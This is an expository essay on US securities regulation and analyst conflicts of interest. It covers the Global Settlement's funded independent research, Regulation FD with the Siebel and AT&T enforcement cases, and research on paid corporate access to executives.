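Results for price targets differ slightly. In *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value*, Allee, Erickson and colleagues (2017) studied more than 61,000 targets from 2010 to 2015. Share prices reached independent analysts' targets within 12 months 74 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for investment banks. A lower target is easier to reach, so this means that independent analysts were less optimistic, not that their targets were closer to the eventual price.

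### The research that the settlement funded

These comparisons mostly cover independent firms in general, and the program's providers could have been better or worse. *Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) compared research that the settlement funded with other research by the same firms, and the funded research appeared to be lower quality. That difference can't be explained only by the consultants choosing bad firms, since the same firms produced both kinds of research.

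Any weakness in the independent research might reflect which companies the analysts had to cover. A research firm normally chooses companies it understands, but the program needed reports on whatever companies the bank covered. A firm that added unfamiliar companies to match the bank's list could have produced weaker reports on them without being careless.

Quality fell in the program's later years, when the providers could no longer expect further funding, which suggests that incentives explain the decline. Suppose a provider received $1 million a year for five years. Careless work in the first year could cost it the remaining $4 million, because the consultant could replace it. In the fifth year, it would have no more payments to lose. The financial crisis also occurred in those later years, but it should have affected the same firms' other research too.

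John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, had worried about renewals for the opposite reason, warning in 2003 that outside firms might avoid criticizing stocks the bank was selling for fear of losing the next contract. There were grounds for this worry, since investigators found that some banks had paid outside analysts for research that only looked objective. The consultant's final say gave providers some protection from a displeased bank. But neither the consultants nor the banks' customers gave providers much reason to keep up their standards as the arrangement neared its end.

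A longer or open-ended program would have reduced this problem. Withholding part of each year's payment until the provider's forecasts could be checked against results would also have helped, though this would have been hard to do for ratings.

### Whether independents kept other analysts honest

The program could have helped even customers who never read the reports. An inflated rating would be more embarrassing for a bank's analyst who knew that an independent rating would appear next to it. Regulators hoped for an effect like this, and a study of earlier years gave them reason to.

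Gu and Xue (2008), in *The superiority and disciplining role of independent analysts*, studied earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2002. Independent analysts' forecasts were less accurate than other analysts', but the other analysts were more accurate and less biased when independents followed the same company. Gu and Xue concluded that the independents' presence disciplined the others. Share prices also responded more closely to errors in the independents' forecasts, which suggests that investors' expectations were nearer to those forecasts than to the other analysts'.

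A reply in the same issue of the journal, Lys and Sunder's (2008) *Endogenous Entry/Exit as an Alternative Explanation for the Disciplining Role*, argued that independents' decisions to start or stop covering companies explained the result better. Suppose an independent firm with few staff covers a company while its earnings are steady and drops it when they become erratic. All analysts will forecast the company's earnings better in the years when the independent covers it, even though the independent has no effect on them.

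The program would have been a better test than Gu and Xue's data, because the settlement, not the independent firms, largely determined which companies needed coverage. But it started soon after the other reforms, so a fall in the banks' optimism could have several causes. Leslie Boni even found, in a 2005 working paper, that the settling banks' ratings became more optimistic after the settlement. GAO notes that the paper did not control for differences between analysts, and most of the other studies GAO reviewed found that ratings became less optimistic.

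Independent analysts may also be a weaker check if they know less than the analysts they are supposed to restrain. *Independent and Affiliated Analysts* (Xue, 2017) models an independent analyst alongside an affiliated one who has better information but a conflict of interest. The independent analyst restrains the affiliated analyst's bias, but sometimes copies the affiliated analyst's rating to be more accurate. A customer whose statement showed two matching buy ratings could then mistake one analyst's opinion for two.

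### Weak access to management

The program's research providers did no banking, which removed one source of optimism, but they still had the other, because they needed help from the companies they covered. Value Line had no banking clients either, and its forecasts were still consistent with a wish to please managers.

Executives may help a small research firm less than a bank, because they have more reason to help analysts whom many investors follow. The program could have improved the providers' standing by making their work available to the big banks' customers, but only if those customers read it.

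Allee and colleagues note that independent analysts often lack the private information, resources and expertise of analysts at banks. It is hard to say how much of the independents' inaccuracy comes from poor access to management. After controlling for analysts' experience, the size of their firms and similar differences, Allee and colleagues found that independents' price targets were no less accurate than the banks'. This seems to favor inexperience over poor access, but analysts build relationships with managers over time, so experience may partly measure access.

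A lack of access to management is harder to fix with money than other differences in resources. A provider could have used its fees to hire better analysts, but not to get time with a chief financial officer.

### After the money ran out

Several people had asked in advance what would happen after five years. Scott Cleland, who led a trade group of independent research firms, complained in Knowledge at Wharton's *What’s Wrong with Spitzer’s Solution to Analyst Bias* that the plan did not address this question. Andrew Metrick, a finance professor at Wharton, saw little evidence that investors would pay enough to keep many independent firms in business.

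A record 112 independent research firms opened in 2003, but only 44 in 2010, the fewest since the early 1990s, according to IR Magazine's *Independent research on the wane* (2011). The consultancy Integrity Research estimated that spending on independent research in 2012 would be 24 percent lower than in 2008. The end of the program can't fully explain the decline. Integrity's chief executive, Sanford Bragg, also blamed falling trading commissions and regulators' shift in priorities from conflicts of interest to controlling inside information. The 2003 record also came before the banks had to supply any reports, when many analysts were leaving banks to start their own firms.

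Goldman tried to build a lasting business out of independent research. Its Hudson Street unit, separate from the required program, sold outside firms' work to institutional investors for a commission. Goldman considered more than 300 firms, chose 11 and bought minority stakes in most of them, according to Fox Business' *Shunned by Clients, Goldman's Independent Research Arm Dies*. It arranged 500 client meetings in 2007 alone, but the research firms said they gained only a handful of clients.

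Goldman closed the unit in 2012, citing weak demand. People at independent firms blamed the unit's connection with Goldman, which they thought made the research look less independent. The required program had the same weakness, since customers received the independent reports through the bank whose judgment the reports were meant to check.

No later rule replaced the subsidy. FINRA's Rule 2241 does not require banks to fund independent research, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Spitzer compared the independent firms' difficulties with those of newspapers competing against free articles online, telling Reuters, "People want the content, they don't want to pay for it." But the settlement's research was free to the banks' customers, and at the banks that tracked readership, few customers had looked at it.

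## Regulation FD and the ban on selective disclosure

Independent research firms could not pay for meetings with the executives of the companies they covered. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which took effect on October 23, 2000, limited the advantage of such access. Companies could still choose whom to meet, but they could no longer give those people important news before everyone else had it.

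### Why the SEC wanted the rule

In the late 1990s, many companies told favored analysts and large investors about coming results before they told the public. Someone who heard on Monday that earnings would disappoint could sell to an uninformed buyer before Wednesday's announcement. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which adopted Regulation FD, compared the practice to insider trading because the profit came from access to executives rather than from skill or hard work. The law punished insider tips severely but was much less clear about companies that briefed analysts.

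The SEC was also concerned about analysts' independence. It feared that executives were using information to win favor, and that analysts were slanting their research to keep receiving it. It cited reports that companies had excluded analysts with negative views from calls and meetings. The SEC reasoned that if every analyst got important news at the same time, an honest analyst would no longer have to fear that rivals were getting it first.

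Nearly 6,000 people and organizations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors, almost all of them in favor, and several were surprised that selective disclosure was legal. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said the rule would bring all investors "into the information loop". Companies once needed analysts to pass on their news, but by 2000 they could broadcast a conference call over the internet.

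One opponent argued that analysts who compete for private information are more likely to find bad news that managers want to hide, and that equal treatment would weaken their incentive to look for it. The SEC replied that a diligent analyst would still have an advantage, but would no longer lose to a rival whom the company liked better. The opponent's argument is strongest for information that analysts get from customers, suppliers or former employees, but the rule does not restrict those sources. It is less convincing for information from managers, who have little reason to volunteer what they want to hide.

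### What the rule requires

The rule binds companies that file reports with the SEC, except foreign ones. It covers statements by their senior officials and by other employees who regularly deal with investors or market professionals. An employee who leaks information in breach of duty is not acting for the company, so the company does not violate the rule. A senior official can't get around the rule by telling a junior employee to disclose the information instead.

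The rule covers disclosures to brokers and their analysts, investment advisers, fund managers, and any shareholder who can be expected to trade on the information. A company may still talk privately to customers, suppliers, regulators and journalists. The SEC left out the press because reporters gather news to publish it, while an analyst's report usually goes to a limited, paying audience.

A company may also give secret information to lawyers, accountants and investment bankers who owe it a duty of trust, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The confidentiality exception does little for a sell-side analyst, who could not publish a forecast based on what the company had said. A fund manager who accepted the same terms and then traded could face insider trading charges. The original rule also exempted credit-rating agencies, but Congress ended that exemption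 in 2010.

The rule covers only material information that is not yet public. Under the definition the SEC took from earlier court rulings, information is material if there is a good chance that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. The SEC listed subjects that deserve particular care, including earnings, mergers, new products and changes of management, but refused to draw a precise line. A $5 million contract, for example, could be material for a small company but not for a large one.

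A company that intentionally discloses material nonpublic information to an analyst must publish it at the same time. A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly after a senior official realizes what has happened. The deadline is 24 hours or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. A company that discovers an accidental disclosure on Friday evening has until trading begins on Monday.

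The company can publish the information by filing a form with the SEC or by using another method that reaches the public broadly. The SEC suggested a press release followed by a conference call that anyone can listen to. Companies now usually report quarterly results this way, which is why researchers have so many calls to study.

### Equal information without equal access

The SEC gave companies' exclusion of critics as one of its reasons for adopting Regulation FD. But the rule does not require a company to talk to anyone, as Altera's treatment of Tad LaFountain showed. It bars companies from disclosing material information selectively but, as the SEC noted when estimating the rule's costs, does not require them to disclose it at all.

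The SEC reasoned that exclusion would hurt analysts less if those with access to management learned nothing important. This is true of advance notice of earnings. But analysts also value details that would not interest an ordinary shareholder, and the rule lets companies share these privately. The SEC compared such details to pieces of a mosaic. A company may give an analyst an immaterial piece even if, unknown to the company, it completes a material picture.

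Suppose an executive at a furniture company mentions over lunch which port most of its containers pass through. One analyst at the table has bought shipping data that show growing delays there, and concludes that the company will run short of stock before Christmas. The executive has revealed nothing that most shareholders would consider important, and the analyst reached the conclusion through their own work. An equally hard-working analyst who was not invited to lunch has the same data but does not know which port the company uses.

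A company can't make material information immaterial by breaking it into small pieces. An executive also can't privately tell an analyst that earnings will be higher than, lower than or even the same as expected. Confirming a forecast can be as valuable as correcting it, because both reduce the analyst's uncertainty. The SEC said the ban also covers hints if their meaning is clear.

Private conversations between companies and analysts remained ordinary. AT&T's investor relations staff typically spoke to analysts at about 30 firms at least twice a quarter, according to Judge Engelmayer (2022), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. AT&T, Inc*. Both the SEC and AT&T agreed that such staff's job is to talk to analysts privately, as long as they disclose nothing material that is not public.

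### Siebel Systems and the limits of parsing

The SEC's first contested Regulation FD case, against the software company Siebel Systems, tested how closely the agency could examine an executive's private remarks. Siebel had paid $250,000 in 2002 to settle an earlier Regulation FD case. In April 2003 its chief executive, Thomas Siebel, said publicly several times that the economy was poor, but forecast that second-quarter software license revenue would rise to between $120 million and $140 million.

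On April 30 the chief financial officer, Kenneth Goldman, attended a private meeting and a dinner with institutional investors. According to the SEC, he told them that the company's activity levels were "good" or "better" and that its pipeline of possible sales was growing. He also said new deals were coming in and the pipeline included some $5 million deals.

One investor at the meeting had sold 108,200 Siebel shares short. After hearing Goldman, the investor closed that position and ended up owning 114,200 shares, according to the SEC's *Siebel Systems, Inc., Kenneth A. Goldman and Mark D. Hanson*. The share price rose about 8 percent the next day, on nearly twice the usual trading volume.

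In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc*, Judge Daniels (2005) compared each private remark with the transcripts of the public calls and dismissed the case without a trial. Thomas Siebel had publicly said he suspected there would be some deals over $5 million, and that about half of each quarter's business came from new customers. He had also forecast higher revenue and explained that the forecast rested on the pipeline, so investors could already infer that the pipeline was growing. The words "good" and "better" in the private remarks only described figures the public already had.

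The SEC had argued that the chief executive described what he suspected would happen, while Goldman described existing deals. Daniels thought this distinction put too much weight on verb tense. He warned that such scrutiny would force executives to become "linguistic experts" or stop speaking spontaneously. He held that the investor's trade was relevant but could not by itself make an immaterial remark material.

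The SEC had a better argument about a question Thomas Siebel had declined to answer in public. Some sales expected in the first quarter had slipped into the second, and analysts repeatedly asked how much of the forecast increase came from these late sales. In an invented example, license revenue is forecast to rise from $110 million to $130 million. Business has not improved if late sales account for the whole $20 million increase, but it has improved by 18 percent if there are no late sales. The public forecast was consistent with either possibility, and a private remark that new deals were coming in made the second more likely.

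Daniels found that the public already had enough information to conclude that business was improving. If so, it is hard to explain why a professional investor who had bet against the company changed sides after the meeting. The investor may have reacted to Goldman's tone, which nobody recorded. A court can compare the words of a private statement with a public transcript, but it can't compare tone that way.

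### AT&T's calls to twenty firms

The evidence against AT&T was much more concrete. In early 2016 its customers were keeping their phones longer, so it was selling fewer new ones. AT&T had missed analysts' average revenue forecast, known as the consensus, in both of the previous two quarters. By March the consensus for the first quarter was more than $1 billion above the company's own estimate.

AT&T briefly considered filing a public notice, according to the complaint by the SEC (2021). Instead, its chief financial officer told an investor conference on March 9 that he "would not be surprised" if phone sales kept falling. When asked for figures, he said he could only talk about the period up to the end of 2015. The company had reason to dislike public warnings, because when it had tried to lower forecasts through the press the previous October, CNBC ran a headline about a revenue miss. The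 chief executive forwarded the headline to colleagues with a sarcastic remark.

From March 9 to April 21, three investor relations executives spoke privately to analysts at about 20 firms. The SEC alleged that they disclosed internal figures for revenue from wireless equipment and for the upgrade rate, the percentage of customers who bought a new phone during the quarter. All of the firms then published revised forecasts. The table shows four of the firms, which the complaint identifies only by letter.

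| Firm | Total revenue forecast before, $ billion | After | Forecast change in equipment revenue before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 41.035 | 39.969 | +10.8% | −19.8% |
| G | 41.753 | 40.180 | +17.5% | −20.2% |
| Q | 41.372 | 40.535 | 0.0% | −14.5% |
| S | 41.691 | 40.567 | +14.1% | −17.3% |
| **Actual result** | **40.535** | | **−6.5%** | |

Firm Q's new revenue forecast exactly matched the figure AT&T reported, but its forecast for equipment revenue got slightly worse, going from 6.5 percentage points too high to 8 points too low. AT&T had known the actual results for a week when it called the firm on April 15. The calls gave analysts enough information to lower their total revenue forecasts, but not an accurate picture of the business. In Lim's model, help from managers makes an analyst's forecast more accurate. Here the managers wanted a low forecast, and accuracy was useful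 to them only as far as it helped them get one.

One of the three executives, Michael Black, allegedly presented internal figures as the consensus. On March 22 he told an analyst that other analysts expected an upgrade rate of about 5 percent and a fall in equipment revenue of about 18 percent. His own chart of their forecasts showed a rate of 6.4 percent and a revenue rise of 1.7 percent. The analyst may have thought the information was already public. Others seem to have understood the purpose of the calls. Firm Q's senior analyst told a client that AT&T was making sure the outliers were "whipped back into line."

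The revenue AT&T announced on April 26 beat the final consensus by 0.1 percent, or about $40 million. Richardson and his coauthors had inferred from thousands of forecasts that managers guide analysts down to a number the company can beat. The AT&T case documents the individual calls through which one company allegedly did this.

AT&T argued that it had repeatedly and publicly disclosed the trend and that falling phone sales had no material effect on its earnings, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. SEC charges AT&T, executives with leaking information to analysts*. Some evidence supported this. Equipment made up only about 8 percent of AT&T's revenue, and the company recorded a loss on the phones it sold. One analyst testified that nobody bought or sold the stock because of the upgrade rate. But other analysts testified that they needed these numbers for their forecasts, and AT&T had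 told staff in training materials that investors generally considered phone sales and revenue material.

In September 2022, Engelmayer ruled that the case should go to trial. He called the evidence that the information was material and nonpublic "formidable", but thought a jury could still find that the three executives had neither known this nor been reckless about it. He also rejected AT&T's argument that Regulation FD violated the company's right to free speech.

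The SEC also compared the quarter with AT&T's past results. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), analysts' first forecasts had been more than 0.5 percent too high in 25 quarters since 2006, and the first quarter of 2016 was the only one in which their final forecasts were below actual revenue. This makes it unlikely that analysts cut their forecasts on their own, although AT&T could point out that phone sales did not usually fall so sharply.

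AT&T settled in December 2022 for $6.25 million, the largest penalty ever in a Regulation FD case, according to the SEC (2022). The penalty equaled about 20 minutes of the company's revenue for the quarter at issue in the case. The three executives paid $25,000 each, and none of the defendants admitted or denied the allegations.

The Siebel and AT&T cases differed mainly in how precise the private information was. At Siebel, Goldman used adjectives to describe a business for which the company had already published a forecast. AT&T's staff allegedly gave analysts numbers that the chief financial officer had recently declined to give in public. Companies can fairly easily train employees not to reveal such numbers, but it is much harder to stop an analyst from learning something from an executive's choice of words.

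### Few cases and small penalties

The AT&T case was only the second Regulation FD case that a defendant fought in court. Engelmayer describes the SEC's enforcement as relatively sparing, and nearly all the other cases settled. The largest penalties he lists before AT&T are $1 million each for the drugmaker Schering-Plough in 2003 and the retailer Office Depot in 2010. In a 2009 case, the SEC fined a chief financial officer $25,000 but took no action against his company, which had quickly published what he disclosed and cooperated with the investigation.

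The SEC intended this restraint. Its head of enforcement said in November 2000 that he would look for egregious violations and for people who deliberately gamed the system, not test the outer limits of the rule. Investors cannot make up for the SEC's restraint with their own lawsuits, because under the rule, failing to make a required disclosure is not in itself securities fraud. The SEC worried that the threat of private suits would make companies afraid to speak at all.

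In a later case, the sports-betting company DraftKings agreed in September 2024 to pay $200,000 over posts that a public relations firm had put on its chief executive's personal social media accounts. The posts described strong growth in states where DraftKings already operated, and they appeared before the company had published its results for the quarter. Anyone could have read them, but few investors would have known to look there for company news.

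### Whether companies said less

Many lawyers and securities firms had predicted that companies unsure of what was material would stop talking. The SEC changed the proposal to reduce this risk. It limited the rule to disclosures to market professionals and shareholders likely to trade, and protected executives who made an honest mistake about whether something was material.

The early evidence did not support the prediction. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies published substantially more forward-looking earnings information after the rule took effect. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to the price after it, which suggests that investors were better informed beforehand.

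In *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003) also found more voluntary disclosure, but only about the current quarter. Analysts disagreed more in their forecasts and seemed to find it harder to forecast beyond that quarter. Heflin and his coauthors found no reliable change in analysts' disagreement, accuracy or bias.

The two studies also differ on how to interpret share prices. Bailey and colleagues found no significant change in volatility around earnings announcements after accounting for the switch by US exchanges in early 2001 from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents. The switch reduced the size of the smallest price movements, and researchers who ignored it could mistake its effect for that of better disclosure.

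Both studies cover a short period that included a recession and a collapse in technology shares, so they provide little evidence about the rule's lasting effects. Both found that the amount of public disclosure rose, which counts against the simplest fear about the rule, that companies would disclose less. But the number of announcements doesn't measure how useful they were. For example, a company that stops privately explaining its three-year plans and instead publishes a forecast for the next three months makes one more announcement but may tell investors less.

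### What favored analysts lost

If companies had been giving analysts important news in private, analysts' reports should have become less valuable when this stopped. Gintschel and Markov (2004) found in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* that the effect of analysts' information on share prices fell by 28 percent. A report that would have moved a $50 share by $1 before the rule would have moved it by about 72 cents afterward.

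Unlike analysts, rating agencies could still receive private information from companies after Regulation FD. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted much more strongly to changes in credit ratings after the rule than before. Ratings gained influence as analysts lost it, which suggests that the falling market had not simply made investors less interested in professional opinions.

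Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, examined analysts who had attended the same university as a senior executive of a company they covered. Before Regulation FD, their recommendations on those companies outperformed their other recommendations by 9.36 percent a year. Afterwards, the advantage was close to zero. In Britain, where the law on selective disclosure did not change, analysts with school ties kept a large advantage.

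The British comparison makes it unlikely that the worldwide fall in technology shares ended the American advantage. It can't separate the effect of Regulation FD from that of the other US reforms of 2002 and 2003, which Britain also lacked. But those reforms mostly concerned bankers, while a school tie connects an analyst to the company's managers, so Regulation FD is the more plausible explanation.

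These findings are compatible with the lack of a reliable change in analysts' average accuracy. Suppose one analyst out of ten used to get private guidance, and all ten now get a public forecast. The favored analyst loses an advantage, but the average error may stay the same or even fall. The results on school ties are therefore better evidence about favoritism than the average for the whole profession.

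They also don't show that friendly analysts lost their access. An old classmate may still get a meeting or the first question on a call, and Mayew found that companies favored bullish analysts on calls after the rule took effect. These analysts seem to have lost the information that was valuable enough to improve their stock recommendations, which is roughly what the rule prohibits companies from sharing selectively.

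### The cost to small companies

A large company that could no longer brief analysts privately could still reach dozens of them on a public call. A small company might have only one or two analysts, who covered it partly because its managers gave them time and information that others lacked. If the rule made that relationship less valuable, the analysts had less reason to keep covering the company.

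Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small companies' cost of capital rose after the rule, meaning that investors demanded a higher return to hold their shares. The effect was stronger for companies that lost analysts and for those with complex information to communicate. An executive can explain an unusual technology better in an hour with one specialist than in a press release.

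Banks were also cutting research then because the boom in share offerings had ended, and those cuts would have hurt small technology companies even without Regulation FD. The cuts less easily explain why the effect was stronger at companies with complex information, although those companies may also have been the most exposed to the crash.

Small companies may also have gained, since Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that forecast bias fell mainly among them after Regulation FD. If Lim's explanation for that bias is right, restricting private help from managers would have made the remaining forecasts less biased but given analysts less reason to cover these companies.

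## Private meetings with management after Regulation FD

Regulation FD limited what executives could say in private, but investors kept paying to meet them. In 2005 the consultancy Greenwich Associates estimated that US institutions had paid brokers about $1.4 billion in commissions for arranging meetings with companies' managers, a service brokers call corporate access. This sum was 36 percent of the commissions they allocated to research, up from about a quarter in 2003, according to Investment Executive's *Study shows institutions moving away from Wall St. research*.

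### How brokers sell meetings

At an investor conference, a broker brings executives from many companies together with its clients. The executives give talks and take questions, and the broker's analyst often moderates. Some executives then meet investors in small groups or one at a time, typically for half an hour. Analysts from rival brokers may be able to watch the talks online, but they usually miss the private sessions, dinners and golf.

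On a non-deal road show, an analyst takes a company's executives to investors' offices, often in several cities over several days. The trip is called "non-deal" because the company is not selling shares or bonds at the time. Each meeting usually lasts at least an hour. The broker often pays for the trip, which may include a private jet. Brokers also take small groups of clients to visit a company's headquarters.

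US investors have traditionally paid for these meetings by sending the broker some of their trades. In *Non-Deal Roadshows, Informed Trading, and Analyst Conflicts of Interest*, Bradley, Jame and Williams (2021) report that one fund employee told them he could attach a note to the payment naming the analyst and the road show, so that the broker's head of research knew whom to credit.

Greenwich estimated that US institutions spent about $900 million on access at conferences and $1.2 billion on road shows in the year to early 2010. IR Magazine reported that they paid $12.1 billion in stock-trading commissions, so the spending on access equaled about 17 percent of that total. A software firm used the estimates to value an average conference meeting at $4,500 and a road-show meeting at $7,500 to $10,000, according to IR Impact's *How the money flows* (2011). Those values imply about 200,000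 conference meetings and 120,000 to 160,000 road-show meetings a year.

These survey figures are rough, and the later ones are no more precise. Quartz's *Big investors spend $2 billion a year to get special access* gives a Greenwich estimate of about $2 billion a year worldwide. If the two estimates are comparable, spending had stopped growing by then.

Bradley and his coauthors saw the payments more directly in trading records from January 2013 to June 2014. In the week of a road show, the organizing broker's commissions from trading that company's shares rose by about 30 percent. Commissions did not rise beforehand, so investors seem to have paid once they knew what the meeting was worth.

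### What analysts get from private conversations

Large companies rarely let outsiders see whom their executives talk to, but one company worth more than $10 billion agreed to log every private contact with brokerage analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. Soltes (2013), in *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, counted 75 contacts, mostly phone calls. A search of all the public sources would have found only about a fifth of them.

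The conversations did little to improve the analysts' forecasts. The average error was 3.8 percent before a conversation and 3.6 percent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts waited 26 days on average before updating a forecast, which suggests they had not learned anything urgent. For those who updated within a week, the error fell a little more, from 4.0 to 3.4 percent.

Analysts had other reasons to call. They could question four executives on the company's public calls but spoke to fifteen in private, including the heads of regions and product lines. Soltes also interviewed four research directors at brokerage firms, who warned against asking the best questions in public because rival analysts would hear them. All four mentioned corporate access as a reason for analysts to meet managers, and one called it "central to the business model". During the year, five analysts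 arranged events that gave 93 investors private meetings with the company's executives, and those five had 28 of the 75 private contacts.

In a survey of 365 analysts published in 2015, Lawrence Brown, Andrew Call, Michael Clement and Nathan Sharp found that more than half spoke directly with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered at least five times a year. The analysts rated private communication with managers as more useful for forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research. However, analysts may overrate a source that is hard to get. Soltes also points out that the survey comments don't establish whether the calls made forecasts more accurate.

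The same survey found that accurate forecasts and profitable recommendations had little direct effect on analysts' pay, according to the Fox School of Business' *Despite regulations, financial analysts say private calls with executives are essential*. An analyst could therefore have good reason to build relationships with executives even if talking to them never improved a forecast.

A much larger study found that access did improve research. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research*, collected data on 2,749 conferences that 107 brokers hosted from 2004 to 2010, and on about 50,000 analyst rating changes. They counted a broker as a company's host if the company appeared at any of the broker's conferences in those years. They excluded rating changes close to earnings announcements, when the company's own news would have moved the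 price. The table shows the average price change over two days, relative to similar shares.

| Who upgraded the stock | Price change | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst whose employer never hosted the company | +2.06% | $1.03 |
| An analyst whose employer hosted the company at some point | +3.15% | $1.58 |
| A host's analyst, within three months after the conference | +3.59% | $1.80 |

Much of this gap comes from other differences between hosts and non-hosts. Hosts tend to be large brokers with well-known analysts, and they issue more of their ratings on small companies, whose prices move more easily. Green and colleagues controlled for these differences and found that a host's upgrade in the three months after a conference moved the price by 0.68 percentage points more than a non-host's, or 34 cents on the $50 share.

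A broker may also invite the companies that its analysts already understand best. To test this, Green and colleagues followed analysts who covered the same company at two different employers. Their rating changes moved the stock price more when they worked for a broker that hosted the company, and even more just after a conference. These price moves did not reverse later, so investors were probably not overreacting. In the three months after a conference, analysts at the host broker also made earnings forecasts that were 5 percent more accurate than other analysts' forecasts.

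These results may differ from Soltes's because the kind of contact differs. Most of the conversations in his log were phone calls, while hosts spend time with executives in person. His data also cover only one cautious company for one year, so they could easily fail to show an improvement of a few percent.

### What investors get from the meetings

Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, obtained the meeting records of another company, worth between $2 billion and $10 billion. Its executives held 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 institutions from November 2004 to March 2010. Solomon and Soltes matched these meetings with the institutions' quarterly shareholding reports.

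When the investors who attended meetings in a quarter had increased their holdings more than usual, the company's shares later beat similar shares by an average of 3.1 percent a month. After other quarters, the shares lagged by 3.5 percent a month. The same investors' trades did not predict returns in quarters when they had no meeting, so general skill does not explain the result well.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because they were estimated from 57 months of one company's share price. The comparison of the same investors in quarters with and without a meeting fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also impossible to tell from quarterly reports whether an investor traded before or after a meeting, but the result held for meetings early in the quarter, which presumably came before most of that quarter's trading.

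Only hedge funds made better trades after meeting management. Advance notice of earnings would have helped every investor who heard it, so Solomon and Soltes doubt that executives were revealing important news. They think hedge funds either asked better questions or combined minor details with what they already knew, which Regulation FD allows.

Road shows gave similar results across many more companies. A financial news service, relying partly on leaks from brokers, had recorded 43,799 road-show visits to cities by 3,541 companies from 2013 to 2019. Bradley and his coauthors found that institutions near the city a company visited traded its shares much more that quarter. The shares these institutions bought most heavily then beat the ones they sold most heavily by 1.43 percent over three months. For institutions elsewhere, the difference was 0.22 percent. (Hedge funds did no better than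 other local institutions in these data.)

Individual investors were worse off after road shows. Their trades normally predict the next week's returns slightly, but not in the two weeks after a road show. Bradley and colleagues found no such change after conferences. Companies publish the dates of conferences and often broadcast the talks, but they almost never disclose road shows, so individuals can't know that they may be trading with someone who has just met the chief executive.

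*The Benefits of Access* (2024) used evidence from inside a large fund manager to examine its meetings with companies, and found that the firm's trades based on these meetings earned unusually high returns. The useful information was mostly soft, such as impressions, rather than figures.

Some investors ask for figures in private meetings. Quartz describes a study in which Jihwon Park and Eugene Soltes placed a researcher in 66 private discussions at two companies in 2015 and 2016. Investors asked a biotechnology firm 26 times how much cash it currently had, and another question in the study was whether the company's expectations for the second quarter were "still valid". An executive who privately confirmed that forecast could have broken Regulation FD. Park and Soltes did not publish the answers.

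### Why a broker avoids offending executives

A broker without an investment bank has no underwriting fees to lose, but it still needs executives to attend its conferences and travel with its analysts. At the average values above, a two-day road show with a company's executives, at six meetings a day, is worth $90,000 to $120,000 to the broker. If the analyst cuts the company's rating to sell, the executives can travel with another broker next time, and no rule requires them to give a reason.

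The executives whose log Soltes studied had a policy of not traveling, holding road shows or attending events with analysts who rated their company unfavorably. About 80 percent of the ratings on its stock were buy or strong buy, and the rest were neutral. The company may have deserved those ratings, but the policy would have given any analyst who disagreed a reason to go no lower than neutral. Analysts told Quartz that other companies behave the same way.

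The conflict resembles the one the Global Settlement addressed, but the settlement did not stop brokers from rewarding analysts for commissions from non-deal road shows.

The evidence that access makes ratings more favorable varies by type of event. Green and colleagues found no significant sign that conference hosts were more optimistic than other analysts. Bradley and colleagues found that brokers who organized a company's road shows gave it clearly more favorable ratings and price targets. This optimism was typically at least three times as large as that associated with underwriting for a company or hosting it at a conference. It peaked around the time of the road show and was greater for road shows likely to bring in more commissions.

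The difference makes some sense because a company can attend ten brokers' conferences in a year but chooses one broker for each road show, so analysts have to compete for the trip.

Companies might also choose the analysts who sincerely like them best. To check this, Bradley and his coauthors used the test that Malmendier and Shanthikumar had applied to underwriters' analysts. The analysts who organized road shows gave favorable ratings but forecast lower short-term earnings than other analysts did. This suggests that they wanted to please managers, although analysts close to a company may simply follow its cautious guidance more faithfully than others do.

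The leaked data on road shows are incomplete. Bradley and colleagues checked the news service against 558 road shows they had learned of from companies and an investor, and found that it had reported only 34 percent of them, and none by Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley or Bank of America. These gaps probably make the measured optimism too small, because an analyst whose road show went unreported would be counted as not having organized one.

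### Who pays in Britain and the European Union

British regulators treated corporate access as a question of whose money fund managers were spending. Trading commissions come out of a fund's assets, so the fund's investors bear the cost. A manager who spends £5,000 of the investors' money on a useless meeting loses nothing personally.

From 2006, British rules allowed fund managers to use clients' commissions only for trading and research. CFA Institute's *Corporate Access* (2013) reports that by 2013 the regulator was investigating whether managers were also using commissions to pay for meetings. In 2014 its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, barred them from paying for corporate access with clients' commissions. The European Union's MiFID II rules went further in 2018 by requiring managers to pay for research separately from trading. Both Britain and the EU have since relaxed that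 requirement.

Payment rules like these can make fund managers more careful about what they buy, but companies can still choose whom they meet. A fund manager who pays for a meeting out of the firm's own profits still gets an advantage over investors who were not there, and the broker who arranged it still depends on the company's goodwill. Independent services that arrange meetings without publishing ratings would do more to remove that conflict of interest.

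### Publishing the meetings, and the case for leaving them private

Solomon and Soltes suggested that companies publish transcripts of their private meetings, as they do for earnings calls. Later, when he was an adviser to a company that arranges such meetings, Soltes proposed publishing minutes without the fund managers' names, so that nobody could copy their trading plans. Bradley and colleagues thought simply disclosing road shows might reduce the harm to individual investors.

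A public list of who met whom, and which broker arranged each meeting, would be the easiest of these measures to carry out. It would let readers discount a buy rating from an analyst who had just taken the company on tour, but it would not show what the executives said. A transcript would, but it would leave out tone and body language, which some investors attend to observe. It would also discourage investors from asking their best questions, for the same reason that analysts save theirs for private calls.

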